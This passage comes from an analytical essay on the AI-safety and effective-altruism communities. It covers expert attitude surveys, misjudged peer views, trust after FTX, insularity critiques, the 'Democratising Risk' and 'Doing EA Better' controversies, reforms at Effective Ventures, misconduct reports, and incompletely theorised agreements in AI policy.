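| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
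| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 17% | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

The safety researchers differ sharply from everyone else on the first three statements, but there are very few of them. Their averages are all multiples of one seventh, so there were probably only seven.

The groups also agree on more than the first three rows suggest. Since 43 per cent thought the risks were overstated and 77 per cent thought researchers should be concerned about them, at least 20 per cent thought both. Those people may well support safety research even if they find the warnings exaggerated.

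Field concludes that experts fall into two worldviews. Some see AI as a tool that people can control, and others see it as an agent that they can't. His evidence is that experts' answers are correlated. For instance, those who think we can always turn AI off also tend to think that it will have no goals of its own. But the answers would also be correlated if opinions were spread evenly from relaxed to worried, so the correlation alone doesn't show that there are two distinct groups.

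Field also suspects that sceptics are often unfamiliar with the safety literature, rather than having considered and rejected it. About 63 per cent of respondents had at most heard of one of its basic ideas, instrumental convergence, which is the tendency of advanced AI systems to pursue the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation, whatever their final goals are. (Field's abstract says that only 21 per cent had heard of it, but in his results this is the share who knew it well or fairly well.) Among people familiar with scalable oversight (ways of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors), 15 per cent agreed that we can always turn AI off, compared with 41 per cent of the others.

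These differences are weak evidence for his explanation. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks are overstated was −0.23, so this knowledge accounts for only about 5 per cent of the variation in the answers. People who already worry about AI also have more reason to read about it.

A small experiment within the survey tests the explanation more directly. Field randomly gave each participant one of four short texts: two warnings about AI, an older warning about technology in general, or a news article that didn't mention catastrophe. Opinions shifted slightly towards concern, but too little for him to say that the texts had any effect. The reading took only five minutes, and only 87 people got that far in the survey. Still, most of the sceptics in the 2023 adversarial collaboration also hardly changed their minds, even after far more reading and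 discussion.

### What people think their colleagues believe

AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* reports on early-2024 surveys of about 125 alignment researchers and 250 effective altruists. AE Studio, a company that pursues neglected approaches to alignment, recruited people through posts on LessWrong and the EA Forum and gave $40 to charity for each eligible response. Nobody knows how many people saw the posts, so the response rate can't be calculated. Respondents first said whether they agreed with a statement, and later whether they thought their community as a whole did.

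Respondents often guessed wrong about their peers' views. About 25 per cent of the effective altruists agreed that longtermist causes should be the movement's main focus, but more than 40 per cent thought the community agreed. They also overestimated how highly the community values intelligence by a factor of about 2.5, and underestimated how much it values hard work and the ability to collaborate. Most alignment researchers did not expect AGI within five years but thought that their colleagues did. They also wrongly thought that their colleagues saw advancing AI's abilities as incompatible with making it safe.

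The alignment researchers did much better on technical matters, and accurately predicted which lines of research their colleagues would find most promising. Perhaps this is because they read one another's papers, but hear about colleagues' broader outlook mainly from those who talk about it most.

The choice of comparison group may also explain the wrong guesses. Respondents were predicting the views of the whole community, but AE Studio checked their predictions against the views of those who answered the survey. If those people weren't typical of the community, a correct prediction would look like a mistake.

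In the discussion under the EA Forum copy of *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, a researcher at Rethink Priorities, which runs the regular EA Survey, gave some reason to think that AE Studio's sample was unrepresentative. That sample had rated global health and animal welfare as more promising than AI risk. In the larger EA Survey, more than 500 employees of effective altruist organisations and more than 800 people doing direct work gave the highest priority to AI risk and biosecurity. AE Studio replied that it had sampled only people who spent more than five hours a week on a cause, and that it had asked how promising each cause was, while Rethink Priorities had asked how much of the available resources each should get. But AE Studio also said that its respondents' predictions came closer to Rethink Priorities' 2020 results than their own opinions did, as one would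 expect if the predictions were right and the sample was unrepresentative.

They also argued about the word "lukewarm", which AE Studio had used for effective altruists' views of longtermism. When Rethink Priorities asked people whether the very long-term future is the most important consideration in doing good, the answers clustered into two groups, one agreeing and one disagreeing. Responses to AE Studio's own questions clustered in the middle. Either pattern can produce an average near the midpoint, but a community with two firm camps has to bargain over a budget that a lukewarm community can settle fairly easily. AE Studio later changed its heading to say that effective altruists "are not collectively aligned" about longtermism.

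The disagreement over priorities is compatible with a good deal of tolerance. In the 2024 EA Survey, at least half of respondents thought that each of the major causes should receive significant resources or more, according to Rethink Priorities' *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?*

Scientists whose own work might be dangerous may misjudge their colleagues too. For *Global Catastrophic Risk and the Drivers of Scientist Attitudes Towards Policy*, Nathan and Hyams (2022) interviewed fifteen researchers for 30 to 80 minutes each. About half worked in AI and half in biotechnology, and four fifths were based in the United States. They recruited participants through their own contacts, then through the interviewees' contacts, and looked for others to fill the gaps. They submitted the article in January 2021, so the opinions probably date from 2020 or earlier.

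Several interviewees said that their colleagues were uninterested in rules for dangerous research or opposed them. One said that most people advancing AI's capabilities would oppose any governance of their work. The interviewees themselves discussed many possible rules in detail, including screening of DNA orders and limits on publishing dangerous results. Nathan and Hyams call this pattern "exceptionalism" because researchers who took a view on policy presented themselves as exceptions among scientists.

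The interviewees may have been right that most of their colleagues were less interested in policy than they were. A researcher who agrees to an hour's interview about catastrophic risk is probably more interested than most, and even some interviewees said they would rather not think about it. If the interviewees were wrong, though, a laboratory could be full of people who would accept stricter rules but never propose them because each expects the others to object. Fifteen interviews with selected people can't show which is true, but a survey of randomly chosen scientists could if it asked for both their own view and their guess at the average view.

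None of this measures how well people understand their opponents, since AE Studio's respondents predicted the views of their own community. A safety researcher could predict other safety researchers' views perfectly and still have a crude idea of what AI ethics researchers think. The 2023 experiment came closer because each group was asked for the other's best arguments.

### Trust, satisfaction and the people who left

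After FTX collapsed in November 2022, Rethink Priorities surveyed effective altruists about the damage. The sample covers the whole movement, including many people who have nothing to do with existential risk. *FTX Community Response Survey Results* reports that satisfaction with the community fell by a small but significant amount. About half of respondents said the crisis had given them concerns about the movement's central organisations, their leaders, and the community and its norms.

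Rethink Priorities' *Updates on community health survey results* describes a follow-up survey that 398 people took a year later. Average satisfaction was 6.77 out of 10, compared with 6.99 shortly after the collapse. Most respondents still trusted Open Philanthropy, 80,000 Hours and the Centre for Effective Altruism, although trust in Open Philanthropy and the Centre had slipped. About 41 per cent thought the movement lacked leadership and 22 per cent disagreed. Among the 304 people who gave reasons for being dissatisfied, 22 per cent named the choice of causes as a very important reason, 20 per cent leadership, 18 per cent scandals, and 16 per cent too much attention to AI, existential risk or longtermism.

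People who had already left the community are the most likely to be missing from these figures. Suppose that 300 of a community's 1,000 members have left as critics, and the 700 who stayed are satisfied. If half of those who stayed and a fifth of those who left answer a survey, 350 answers will come from satisfied people and 60 from critics. Critics will then make up 15 per cent of the answers, about half their true share of 30 per cent, even though the overall response rate of 41 per cent would be high for a survey of this field.

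| True share of critics | Share the survey finds |
|---|---|
| 10% | 4% |
| 30% | 15% |
| 50% | 29% |
| 70% | 48% |

At these response rates, critics would have to outnumber satisfied people by five to two to make up half of the responses. In practice, not all critics leave, and some people leave because of a new job or a baby, so the true bias is probably smaller than the table shows.

Departures can also make a community look happier even if nobody's satisfaction has changed. If 800 members rate their satisfaction at 8 and 200 rate it at 4, the average is 7.2. If half of the unhappy members leave, the average among the rest rises to nearly 7.6.

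In the 2024 EA Survey, people who gave longtermist causes a higher priority also tended to be more satisfied with the community. If less satisfied members are more likely to leave, those who remain will agree more about existential risk even if nobody has persuaded anyone. However, average satisfaction was 6.25 among members who joined before 2010 and 7.55 among those who joined in 2024. If most dissatisfied members had left, the longest-standing members should have been among the most satisfied. Either many dissatisfied long-standing members stay, or members' satisfaction declines faster than dissatisfied members leave.

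Surveys can also overrepresent dissatisfied people. A Rethink Priorities staff member pointed out that the FTX crisis may have motivated some people to take the first survey to express their dissatisfaction. In the follow-up, people invited by email were more satisfied than the other respondents, who came mostly through the EA Forum. The emails went to people who had already shown some goodwill by taking an earlier survey and agreeing to hear about others. Average satisfaction could therefore change from one year to the next just because the mix of invitations changed.

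In the follow-up, 31 per cent of respondents said they had stopped referring to "EA" while continuing to promote its projects or ideas. This will make later surveys harder to run, because some of these people may ignore a questionnaire addressed to effective altruists, although they do the same work as before.

Surveys of organisations can also draw few responses. Rethink Priorities' *Meta Coordination Forum 2024 Talent Need Survey* got 25 responses from people at a meeting of the movement's leaders, but a shorter version sent to other organisations got only seven. Respondents who complete most of a questionnaire may still skip important questions. *From Paperclips to Bombs*, a study of discussions about AI risk on LessWrong, cites an average IQ of 134 among the site's members but warns that only a quarter of survey respondents had given a figure. People with ordinary scores presumably had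 less reason to report them, which would inflate the average.

### Whether people feel able to say what they think

People who distrust an organisation may still criticise it openly, so low trust doesn't show that they are afraid to do so. Anonymous surveys bring out opinions that people might not express under their own names, but we can't tell from the answers alone whether anyone had been hiding those opinions.

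AE Studio's *Survey for alignment researchers* promised anonymity, and some respondents commented that the field was small, insular and too influenced by a few thinkers. Others worried that it had no good way of correcting its mistakes. AE Studio had a language model summarise these comments and did not count how many people made each complaint, so readers can't tell from the summary how common each one was.

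Interviewers can make criticism easier by asking everyone for it, because an interviewee who criticizes the field is then only answering the question. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) is a series of interviews with 17 specialists, held between March 2023 and February 2024. The interviewer asked each of them whether the AI safety community had made any big mistakes, and asked them to give their own views rather than defer to others. But a named researcher talking to someone from the same field still has reasons to be tactful.

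Caution can also affect numerical answers. In the comments under *Existential risk from AI survey results*, one person recalled feeling uneasy about giving their real probabilities in a 2020 survey of alignment and strategy researchers. They had also noticed that they unintentionally gave unusually low estimates of near-term AI progress after talking to people who might be put off by high ones. If many people do this, a survey will understate how far apart opinions are.

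A list experiment could estimate how many people withhold criticism, without asking anyone to admit to it. Half of the respondents see four harmless statements, such as "I have changed jobs since 2022", and report only how many are true of them. The other half see the same four and a fifth, "I have kept a criticism of a funder to myself." If the averages are 1.9 and 2.2, the difference suggests that about 30 per cent of people have held back a criticism, though no respondent has revealed whether they did. The method needs a large sample. With 125 people, the margin of error would be about 35 percentage points in either direction, making the estimate too imprecise to be useful. With 2,000, roughly the size of the 2024 EA Survey, it would fall to about 9 points.

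### The culture of AI safety

*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, takes a different approach to the complaint about insularity by examining four activities: community-building through web forums and career advice, AI forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. Ahmed and colleagues argue that people interested in effective altruism, longtermism and existential risk have merged into one "epistemic community", with shared values and methods of producing knowledge. In their account, recruiting people and producing research reinforce each other. They add that members now work in technology companies, universities and policy organisations, and so continue to influence what governments and the public think about AI.

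One example is an imaginary student who joins a campus group, reads Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, follows the forums and chooses a career in AI safety. By the time the student works at a company building language models, the same community has supplied the reading, the career advice and the research on making the models safer. Prizes can have a similar influence, since a sponsor chooses the question and the judges, and entrants have to learn the community's vocabulary to compete.

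Some other evidence fits this account. *From Paperclips to Bombs* explains that LessWrong's moderators check every newcomer's first contribution against the community's standards, and that established users' votes count for more. These practices keep out careless writing, but they may also discourage people who reject the community's assumptions. The alignment researchers who complained of insularity to AE Studio were describing much the same thing from inside. But the imaginary student is less typical than the story implies, because most people who went into AI safety after the 2022 introductory course had already wanted to when they applied.

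The study's main weakness is that Ahmed and colleagues deliberately left parallel communities, such as AI ethics, largely out of it. Virologists also train their successors, award prizes and read the same journals, and these shared habits don't make their findings wrong. Showing that AI safety is unusually closed would require comparing how often it and another young field change a conclusion after outside criticism. AE Studio's surveys also suggest the community is less uniform than the phrase "shared values" implies, since effective altruists put significantly more weight on compassion, and alignment researchers on liberty.

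Critics of the field have drawn on the study. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* uses the study's account of a culture that drives much current research and policy. The study appeared in a special journal issue. According to Tech Policy Press' *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, the issue's editors think that a few rich industrialists limit what people can say in mainstream computer science. Safety researchers who left academia to think more freely might recognise this complaint. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* acknowledges that these researchers escaped some of academia's drawbacks by building their own institutions, but suggests they may also have lost some of its strengths.

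The study drew little argument on LessWrong, where many of the people it describes would have seen it. One reader found the introduction hard to follow and could not see the main point. The person who posted the link explained that they hadn't written the paper, and another comment was about formatting.

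## Case reports of criticism and personal conflict

Few people on LessWrong argued with Ahmed and colleagues. Criticism from inside the field has been received more harshly, at least by the critics' own accounts. The best-known example is *Democratising Risk*, which named the techno-utopian approach. Cremer and Kemp released it as a preprint in 2021, when Kemp was at CSER and Cremer was at FHI. FHI's director, Bostrom, had written the definition of existential risk that the paper attacks.

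### The case against relying on one approach

Cremer and Kemp credit the techno-utopian approach with establishing the field and drawing attention to human extinction. They object to relying on it alone, because most people probably do not share its values. Self-described transhumanists, for instance, come from a narrow group. In a 2007 survey of 760 members of the World Transhumanist Association, 90 per cent were men and the median age was in the early thirties. Cremer and Kemp accept that an unpopular view can be right, but because people are so uncertain about morality, they think it reckless to let any single unusual view guide decisions that affect everyone.

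The evidence that these values are unpopular is weaker than the argument requires. The 2007 survey describes the people who joined a transhumanist association, and Cremer and Kemp acknowledge that nobody knows how many other people would accept its premises. One survey they cite even found some support for adding more people to the world, depending on the context.

Cremer and Kemp argue that scholars in this field have deliberately sought influence and gained it, in answer to the objection that scholars only explore ideas and leave the decisions to others. A report by the UN Secretary-General mentions existential risks, Boris Johnson referred to Ord as British prime minister, and a think tank, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, passes the field's advice to the British government.

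They worry about this influence because of "response risk", the danger that people who try to prevent a catastrophe will do more harm than good. Expected-value calculations can make nearly any sacrifice look worthwhile to a government that trusts them. Bostrom has estimated that 10^38 simulated minds per century could live in our supercluster of galaxies if our descendants turned its planets and stars into computers. By that estimate, an action that raises the chance of one such century by one in a billion billion is worth 10^20 lives, more than ten billion times the number of people now alive.

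Cremer and Kemp recommend that researchers state their assumptions openly, adopt newer methods of risk assessment from other fields, support several approaches, and submit their policy proposals to democratic judgement. The last recommendation is the easiest to dispute, since the public can be wrong too and future people cannot take part. Cremer and Kemp leave some room for experts to overrule popular moral intuitions, but only if the experts have strong arguments.

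### Twenty-seven revisions

In her Vox article *How effective altruists ignored risk* (2023), Cremer recalls that disagreeing with some of effective altruism's core assumptions had become exhausting. She and Kemp hoped their criticism would make room for other approaches.

*Doing EA Better*, a post that about ten effective altruists published anonymously in January 2023, gives a more detailed account of what happened next. They write that the paper went through 27 revisions and almost as many reviewers to make it conciliatory enough for effective altruists to take seriously. Some readers still called it combative, uncharitable and harsh, and some accused Cremer and Kemp of "courage-signalling", or criticising in order to look brave. According to the post, the two lost "sleep, time, friends, collaborators, and mentors". The post also alleges that several senior people in the field tried to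 prevent publication, largely for fear of offending powerful funders, and that the dispute caused serious conflict within CSER for much of 2021.

This account is partly second-hand and doesn't name any of the senior people. Most of the anonymous group worked on existential risk, but a reader can't tell whether any of them were at CSER at the time or had seen the reviews. The number of revisions is also hard to interpret. Academic journals usually ask two or three people to review a paper, so 27 rounds is very unusual, but some of the reviewers may have been helping the pair win over a hostile audience, and others may have found real mistakes. Someone would need to read the drafts and comments to tell pressure from ordinary editing.

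The group describes colleagues' fear of funders, but no threat from any funder. If a collaborator withdraws from a paper for fear of losing a grant, the remaining authors lose him whether or not the fear is justified. Whether it is justified does matter a good deal to the field. If a funder punishes critics, researchers need other sources of money. If it doesn't, it has to convince them of that, perhaps by visibly renewing the grants of people who have attacked it.

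Shared grants help explain why colleagues might object to a paper they agree with. Suppose a critical paper has a 5 per cent chance of losing an institute the grant that pays the critic and nine colleagues. The critic gets the credit, but the colleagues bear nine tenths of the risk. Each of them has a reason to ask for a softer version, or for no paper, even if the funder would probably not mind.

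Later events suggest that the critics were not shut out of the field, whatever they lost in 2021. In 2024 the paper became the second chapter of Beard and Hobson's anthology, after the history by Beard and Torres. Kemp was still at CSER when he and eight others published their review of the field's literature. Open Philanthropy, the largest funder, paid for the review and so supported work by one of its critics. But the review was mostly statistical and was by nine people, so the grant is weak evidence of how Open Philanthropy would have treated a proposal from Kemp to continue his critique.

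Leading effective altruists also said publicly that work like the pair's was valuable. But the anonymous group complained in 2023 that these leaders had not since discussed the paper's content in any detail. Critics can find such praise frustrating because it gives them no argument to answer.

### "Doing EA Better"

The anonymous group set out its own complaints in a post of more than 20,000 words. Its members had reached most of them separately, and only learned in private conversations that others agreed. Most of them lived on insecure grants, or on savings while they applied for funding. They had written most of the post before FTX collapsed, so the scandal did not prompt their criticism, although they thought it would make people more willing to listen.

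*Doing EA Better* claims that effective altruists welcome shallow criticism and resist deep criticism. An example of shallow criticism is saying that the movement should rate an intervention 12 per cent higher. Deep criticism rejects one of the movement's basic methods, challenges its politics or attacks a prominent person. The claim is partly true by definition, because the paper's description of deep criticism also includes writing that sounds as if it comes from an outsider, which readers are more likely to take as hostile.

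As an illustration, the group cites an essay entered in a contest for criticism of effective altruism. The essay warned of the risks of taking money from cryptocurrency billionaires such as Bankman-Fried, and its writer used a pseudonym for fear of damaging their career. It won nothing, though the judges may simply have preferred other entries. It looked prescient after FTX collapsed, though its warning was about conflicts of interest rather than fraud. The group's argument does not depend on this example.

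Stories like these show how fear of funders can discourage criticism, but not how often it does. Suppose 40 people in each of two communities have a serious criticism to make. In the first, 36 keep quiet and four publish, three of whom lose a job or a grant. In the second, all 40 publish, and three lose a job or a grant. Each community produces three stories of mistreated critics, but a critic who publishes has a 75 per cent chance of such a loss in the first and a 7.5 per cent chance in the second. To tell the two apart, someone would have to count the critics who published without any trouble. Those critics have little reason to write about their experience, and the 36 who kept quiet would be even harder to find.

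The group ended with a long list of proposals, many with deadlines. It wanted the movement to pay known critics for a year to write at length, and to stop managers from pressuring staff not to publish critical work. It proposed an independently run foundation to investigate effective altruism and other philanthropy. It also wanted elected leaders whom members could recall, and collective decisions about grants within five years.

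The group also proposed giving every user's vote equal weight on the EA Forum, where readers vote comments up or down and the site hides those with low scores. Established users' votes count for more, in some cases 10 or 16 times as much as a newcomer's. A comment with 15 votes and a score of −5 could therefore have 13 ordinary votes in favour and two votes against that count for nine each, although it looks as if five people liked it and ten disliked it. Equal votes would protect unpopular opinions from a few senior users, but would also make it easier for somebody to swing a discussion by opening a dozen accounts.

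The proposals for democracy have a similar weakness. The group complains that effective altruists are mostly white men from rich countries with similar degrees and opinions. If these people elected the movement's leaders, the winners might well be as orthodox as the present ones. Cremer and Kemp wanted to consult the public, who are much more varied. The group also called for more diversity, but thought it would have only a limited effect on decisions without democracy.

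### Replies and reforms

Within days, Young (2023) replied in *Possible changes to EA, a big upvoted list* that the reforms were buried at the bottom of a very long post. He thought that a set of core people governs the movement and would be more likely to act if they had less to read and a clear sign of what the community wanted, so he invited readers to vote on each idea separately. But he held the vote on the EA Forum, where established users would have had the most influence over the result because of the extra influence the group wanted to remove.

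The critics believed that prominent funders meant it when they said they valued pluralism, but doubted that the funders would act on it when judging real applications. The group, which posted as ConcernedEAs, said it would probably stay anonymous until it saw "costly signals" that deep criticism would not damage people's careers, funding or social lives. A costly signal is one that is hard to fake, such as a long grant to a known opponent. The disagreement is hard to settle because, while the critics stay anonymous, no funder can give them such a grant and nobody can check whether funders treated their past applications fairly. Not all critics stayed anonymous, and in 2023 a number of researchers signed a public statement in favour of pluralism.

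Three people responded more practically, spending part of 2023 reviewing possible reforms. One of them, Julia Wise of the community health team at the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), interviewed about 20 people in six countries and catalogued nearly everything posted about reform on the EA Forum in the previous year. *Project on organizational reforms in EA* (Wise, Gooen and Donald, 2023) reports that few of the ideas were clear wins. Often some thoughtful people considered a proposal promising while others thought it would do harm. Having a wider range of funders seemed more clearly beneficial, but also harder to achieve.

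Wise and her colleagues had ties to the organisations they were examining. *Update on project on reforms at EA organizations* discloses that Wise also sat on GiveWell's board and that Donald worked at Open Philanthropy. As insiders, they probably knew better than outsiders which ideas people would accept. But a critic who thinks that Open Philanthropy, the largest funder, has too much power would be unlikely to choose one of its employees to assess proposals for breaking it up. The project also involved only about two months of one person's work. Its founders first called it a "taskforce" but later regretted the name because it made the project sound more official than it was.

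The largest changes were at Effective Ventures (EV), the charity that housed CEA and about a dozen other projects. Zach Robinson, who became head of EV's American branch in January 2023 and later also led CEA, describes them in *Reflections and lessons from Effective Ventures*. The table compares some of the anonymous group's proposals with what EV and the reform project did, and with the later state of the field.

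| Proposal | Deadline | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Protection for whistleblowers | 6 months | EV revised its own policy, and Wise and colleagues wrote a guide for others |
| Detailed reporting of conflicts of interest by grant-makers | None | EV introduced formal reporting for its trustees and chief executives, and Wise and colleagues produced advice for grant-makers |
| Public lists of the kinds of money that funders refuse | 6 months | EV keeps a private list of donors from whom it will not accept money |
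| Democratic control of institutions | 3 years | EV replaced all its trustees, but by appointment |
| Splitting up the big funders | 3 years | Open Philanthropy is still the largest, under a new name |

The organisations mostly adopted reforms that any well-run charity might want, and kept control over who makes decisions. The anonymous post may have contributed little even to these changes. EV had appointed its first British chief executive in November 2022, two months before the post appeared. Robinson attributes most of the reforms to the FTX crisis, and says the boards had begun to discuss changes before it.

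### Handling complaints about people

A complaint about someone's behaviour needs to be handled differently from a criticism of their ideas. Anyone can read *Democratising Risk* and judge its argument, but a report of harassment may depend on what happened between two people in private, and the person who makes it may not want colleagues to know. Debating it publicly can hurt both the complainant and the accused without establishing the facts.

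Private complaints are difficult to handle in a small field where people work, live and socialise together. Suppose a junior researcher says that a senior colleague harassed her at a party. He shares a house with her manager, advises the fund that pays her, and is a trustee of the charity that employs the person who receives complaints. If she goes to the fund, she may worry about her next grant. She would have good reason to say nothing even if everyone she could tell behaved impeccably.

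EV had several of these overlaps within one charity. In November 2022 it housed a careers adviser (80,000 Hours), a grantmaker (EA Funds) and an employer of researchers (GovAI), along with CEA and its community health team. Its trustees were legally responsible for all of them.

Organisations usually deal with such conflicts through recusal, where people with a personal interest in a case take no part in deciding it. Two of EV's trustees, Nick Beckstead and Will MacAskill, also held positions at the FTX Foundation, so they recused themselves from everything to do with FTX. Recusal works badly on a small board. When Robinson wrote his account, EV's British board had three trustees and its American board had four. If one of three trustees is the subject of a complaint and another is a close friend, only one person is left to decide.

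The community health team gives people somewhere outside their own workplace to report problems. It can listen, advise, and help CEA decide whom to admit to its conferences. A central team can also notice patterns. If three people at different institutes report unwanted advances by the same man only to their own institutes, each institute has a single complaint and may do little about it. A central team that hears from all three has much stronger grounds for action.

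But the team is part of a charity and has no legal powers, so it cannot make anyone answer questions or hand over messages. It also cannot dismiss people who work for other organisations. A promise of confidentiality limits it further. If the complainant doesn't want the accused to know she has spoken, the team can't put the allegation to him. It may then have to choose between acting without hearing his side and leaving other people unwarned.

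The team's advice also influences decisions about jobs. EV, for example, consulted it about prospective trustees. This may keep a dangerous person off a board, but a candidate could also lose a position because of an allegation they have never heard. *Doing EA Better* said that people who run local groups should not have to worry about losing their funding if they disagree with the team. This doesn't show that anybody had lost funding this way, but it suggests that the team's influence can make some people wary of it. The team would be more useful to them if it published how often it advises funders and employers, and whether the people concerned can reply.

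### The misconduct reports of 2023

On 3 February 2023, TIME published accounts from seven women connected to effective altruism who said they had experienced misconduct in the community, ranging from harassment and coercion to sexual assault. They alleged that effective altruism itself was partly to blame. One of them, Keerthana Gopalakrishnan, had written on a forum in November 2022 that the community's culture was hostile to women and that men controlled most of the access to funding and opportunities. She declined to publicly describe the incident that led her to write the post.

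Some of the replies alarmed Gopalakrishnan. According to TIME, one commenter called her post "bigoted" against people in polyamorous relationships, and another said it would "pollute the epistemic environment" and was "net-negative for solving the problem". These commenters were judging a safety warning by the standards they would use for a research paper. It is reasonable to ask for evidence before punishing a particular person, but Gopalakrishnan was describing a general danger. A woman who saw the replies might well conclude that she would have to win an argument before anyone would help her.

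A month later, Bloomberg published further allegations, mainly about the rationalist community, which overlaps with effective altruism. *Abuse in LessWrong and rationalist communities in Bloomberg*, a forum post, quotes part of the article. One woman said she had heard stories of sexual misconduct by male leaders. When she asked about them, her peers treated the alleged misconduct as a minor character flaw compared with the threat of an AI apocalypse. She later accused an AI researcher she had dated of sexual misconduct against her and reported him to the San Francisco police.

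If Bloomberg's source is accurate, the peers' reasoning resembles the expected-value arithmetic that Cremer and Kemp criticise. If a man's research might save billions of lives, almost any harm he does to one person looks small. The comparison is misleading even on its own terms, because it counts the research he might produce but not the work lost when others leave the field to avoid him. It also assumes that no one else could do what he does.

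Members of the movement disagreed about how far its culture was responsible, but the reports troubled some of its supporters. *Why effective altruism struggles on sexual misconduct* (2023), published in Vox's Future Perfect section, called the stories in TIME horrifying and infuriating. The journalist who wrote it considers herself part of the community, and she asked what would have to change to prevent such things from happening again. The article's headline material questioned whether the movement could police itself.

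EV also investigated reports of sexual misconduct by one of its British trustees, who has since left the board. Robinson writes that these allegations led EV to revise its policies on harassment and misconduct. The new policies give people more points of contact, explain when a complaint goes to someone more senior, and make anonymous reporting easier. These changes address some of the difficulties a complainant faces when her manager is a friend of the accused. They help less if the details of an incident would identify her, as they often would in an institute of fifteen people.

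The seven women were not a random sample, so their accounts can't show whether misconduct is more common in this community than in university departments or technology companies. A count of formal complaints wouldn't show this either, because an organisation with ten complaints a year may have more misconduct than one with two, or it may have staff who trust its procedures. If EV's new rules work, reports could rise at first while misconduct falls. An anonymous survey that asked people in several communities the same questions would give a fairer comparison, although people who had left because of misconduct would again be the hardest to reach.

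### Private and public investigations

Serious allegations often lead to calls for an independent investigation, but an investigator who can get people to talk may not be able to publish what they say. EV paid the law firm Mintz to examine its relationship with FTX. The lawyers conducted dozens of interviews, reviewed tens of thousands of messages and documents, and found no evidence that anybody at EV had known about the fraud. This and related legal work cost more than $750,000. EV has no plans to release further details, since doing so could expose confidences and waive legal protections.

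In November and December 2022, EV also required its staff to get central approval for any public comment about FTX. The policy became much looser in February 2023, and it was narrower than the lifelong non-disparagement agreements at OpenAI. EV's lawyers had warned that public statements carried a serious legal risk, and a careless remark by someone at one project could have cost all the others money. But people outside saw only that the leaders had gone quiet, and Robinson acknowledges that some felt ignored or thought EV was deliberately hiding information.

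In November 2023 Wise and colleagues said they would like a comprehensive investigation into the movement's connections with FTX, and more capacity to look into organisations or individuals "where something shady might be happening". Robinson doubts that a public inquiry would be worth the money. People with relevant information might speak only if the investigator promised to keep the details private, and a report without details would not satisfy people who distrust the leaders. Sceptics would not believe an investigator from inside the movement, and he thinks an outsider would struggle to understand it.

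His doubts about outsiders are the weakest part of this argument. Outside investigators regularly examine hospitals, churches and police forces whose customs are unfamiliar to them, and they can ask insiders to explain what they don't understand. His point about confidentiality is harder to answer. A partial solution, which he mentions but expects little from, is to study how the system failed without trying to identify culprits, as aviation investigators do after a crash. A report on those failures could show which warnings were not acted on and why, but not whom people could trust.

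EV is now separating its projects into independent charities. Once each has its own board, a complaint about a trustee will no longer concern someone with authority over a funder, a research centre and the community health team at once. But the charities' staff will still often have the same friends, and many will still depend on the same donor.

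## Joint workshops and statements by people who disagree

Researchers who reject one another's methods or distrust one another's institutions have still held conferences together and signed the same documents. They often support the same proposals for different reasons.

### Agreeing on what to do but not why

Courts face the same problem, as the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein described in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995). Judges with different moral and political views have to decide cases together, so they agree on the result and a fairly narrow explanation for it, without settling the deeper principles. Two judges might agree that the police needed a warrant to search a phone, although one cares most about privacy and the other about limiting the power of the state. When judges can't agree on a principle, they turn to a more specific question. Sunstein sees this as a source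 of stability and a way for people to respect those they disagree with.

In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law* (2007), Sunstein adds a second kind of agreement, in which people accept the same abstract phrase but disagree about what it means. People writing a constitution may all accept "freedom of speech" but disagree about what it protects. The people who later live under it need the first kind of agreement, on particular rules and practices.

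In 2021 Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas proposed using incompletely theorised agreements in AI policy. They worried about a split between people who study the harms AI does now and people who study more extreme dangers that may come later. Policymakers who see the two groups quarrelling may treat them as rival lobbies and listen to neither. Stix and Maas thought such an agreement made sense when the dispute looked unlikely to end soon and a practical problem couldn't wait. Their suggestions included norms for publishing research that others could misuse, rules for military AI and measures against disinformation.

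Stix and Maas supported the proposal with historical examples. In the 1950s and 1960s, technical and social scientists who opposed anti-missile defences agreed closely on policy and helped bring about the 1972 treaty limiting such defences. Nanotechnology researchers, by contrast, argued so publicly in 2003 that they left the public with a caricature of their field. These cases illustrate the idea but don't test it, because Stix and Maas picked them and because experts who agree can still be wrong.

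Suppose Maya studies hiring software that discriminates against women, and Tom fears that advanced AI will escape human control. Both support a law that gives outside testers three weeks with every new AI model before its release. Maya expects the testers to catch biased systems and Tom expects them to catch dangerous ones, so neither has to persuade the other. But Maya thinks the benefits justify a delay of at most four weeks, while Tom would accept two years. If Tom's allies propose extending the testing period to six months, Maya will oppose them.

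The pact can break in other ways too. If the testers have only 100 hours, Maya and Tom will want them to run different tests. They might also disagree if a company used a powerful model internally for a year without releasing it. Tom would be alarmed and want to extend the law to cover internal use, but Maya would see little reason to, because no job applicant would have dealt with the model yet.

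Stix and Maas acknowledge that people who agree without having discussed their reasons may not know where their agreement ends. They call such agreements a stopgap, and warn that settling early on one policy could cut short a conversation that would have led both sides to a better policy. In their view, the worst result is an agreement on something as broad as "responsible AI development", which hides the dispute without producing a policy.

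### The Cambridge conference and its special issue

A conference requires less agreement than a statement, since each speaker answers only for their own paper. CSER held the first Cambridge Conference on Catastrophic Risk in 2016, with funding from the Templeton World Charity Foundation and the Future of Life Institute. Many of the papers appeared in a special issue of the journal *Futures* in 2018. *Working together to face humanity's greatest threats*, by Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh, introduces the issue's 14 articles, written by specialists in subjects including ecology, law, urban planning and chemical weapons.

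Several contributors thought the field paid too much attention to sudden disasters such as asteroid impacts. Maas and two co-authors wrote about "boring apocalypses", in which civilisation declines slowly through several connected failures. Other contributors still thought sudden disasters were worth studying, and one article assesses ambitious, untested ways to prevent a supervolcano from erupting.

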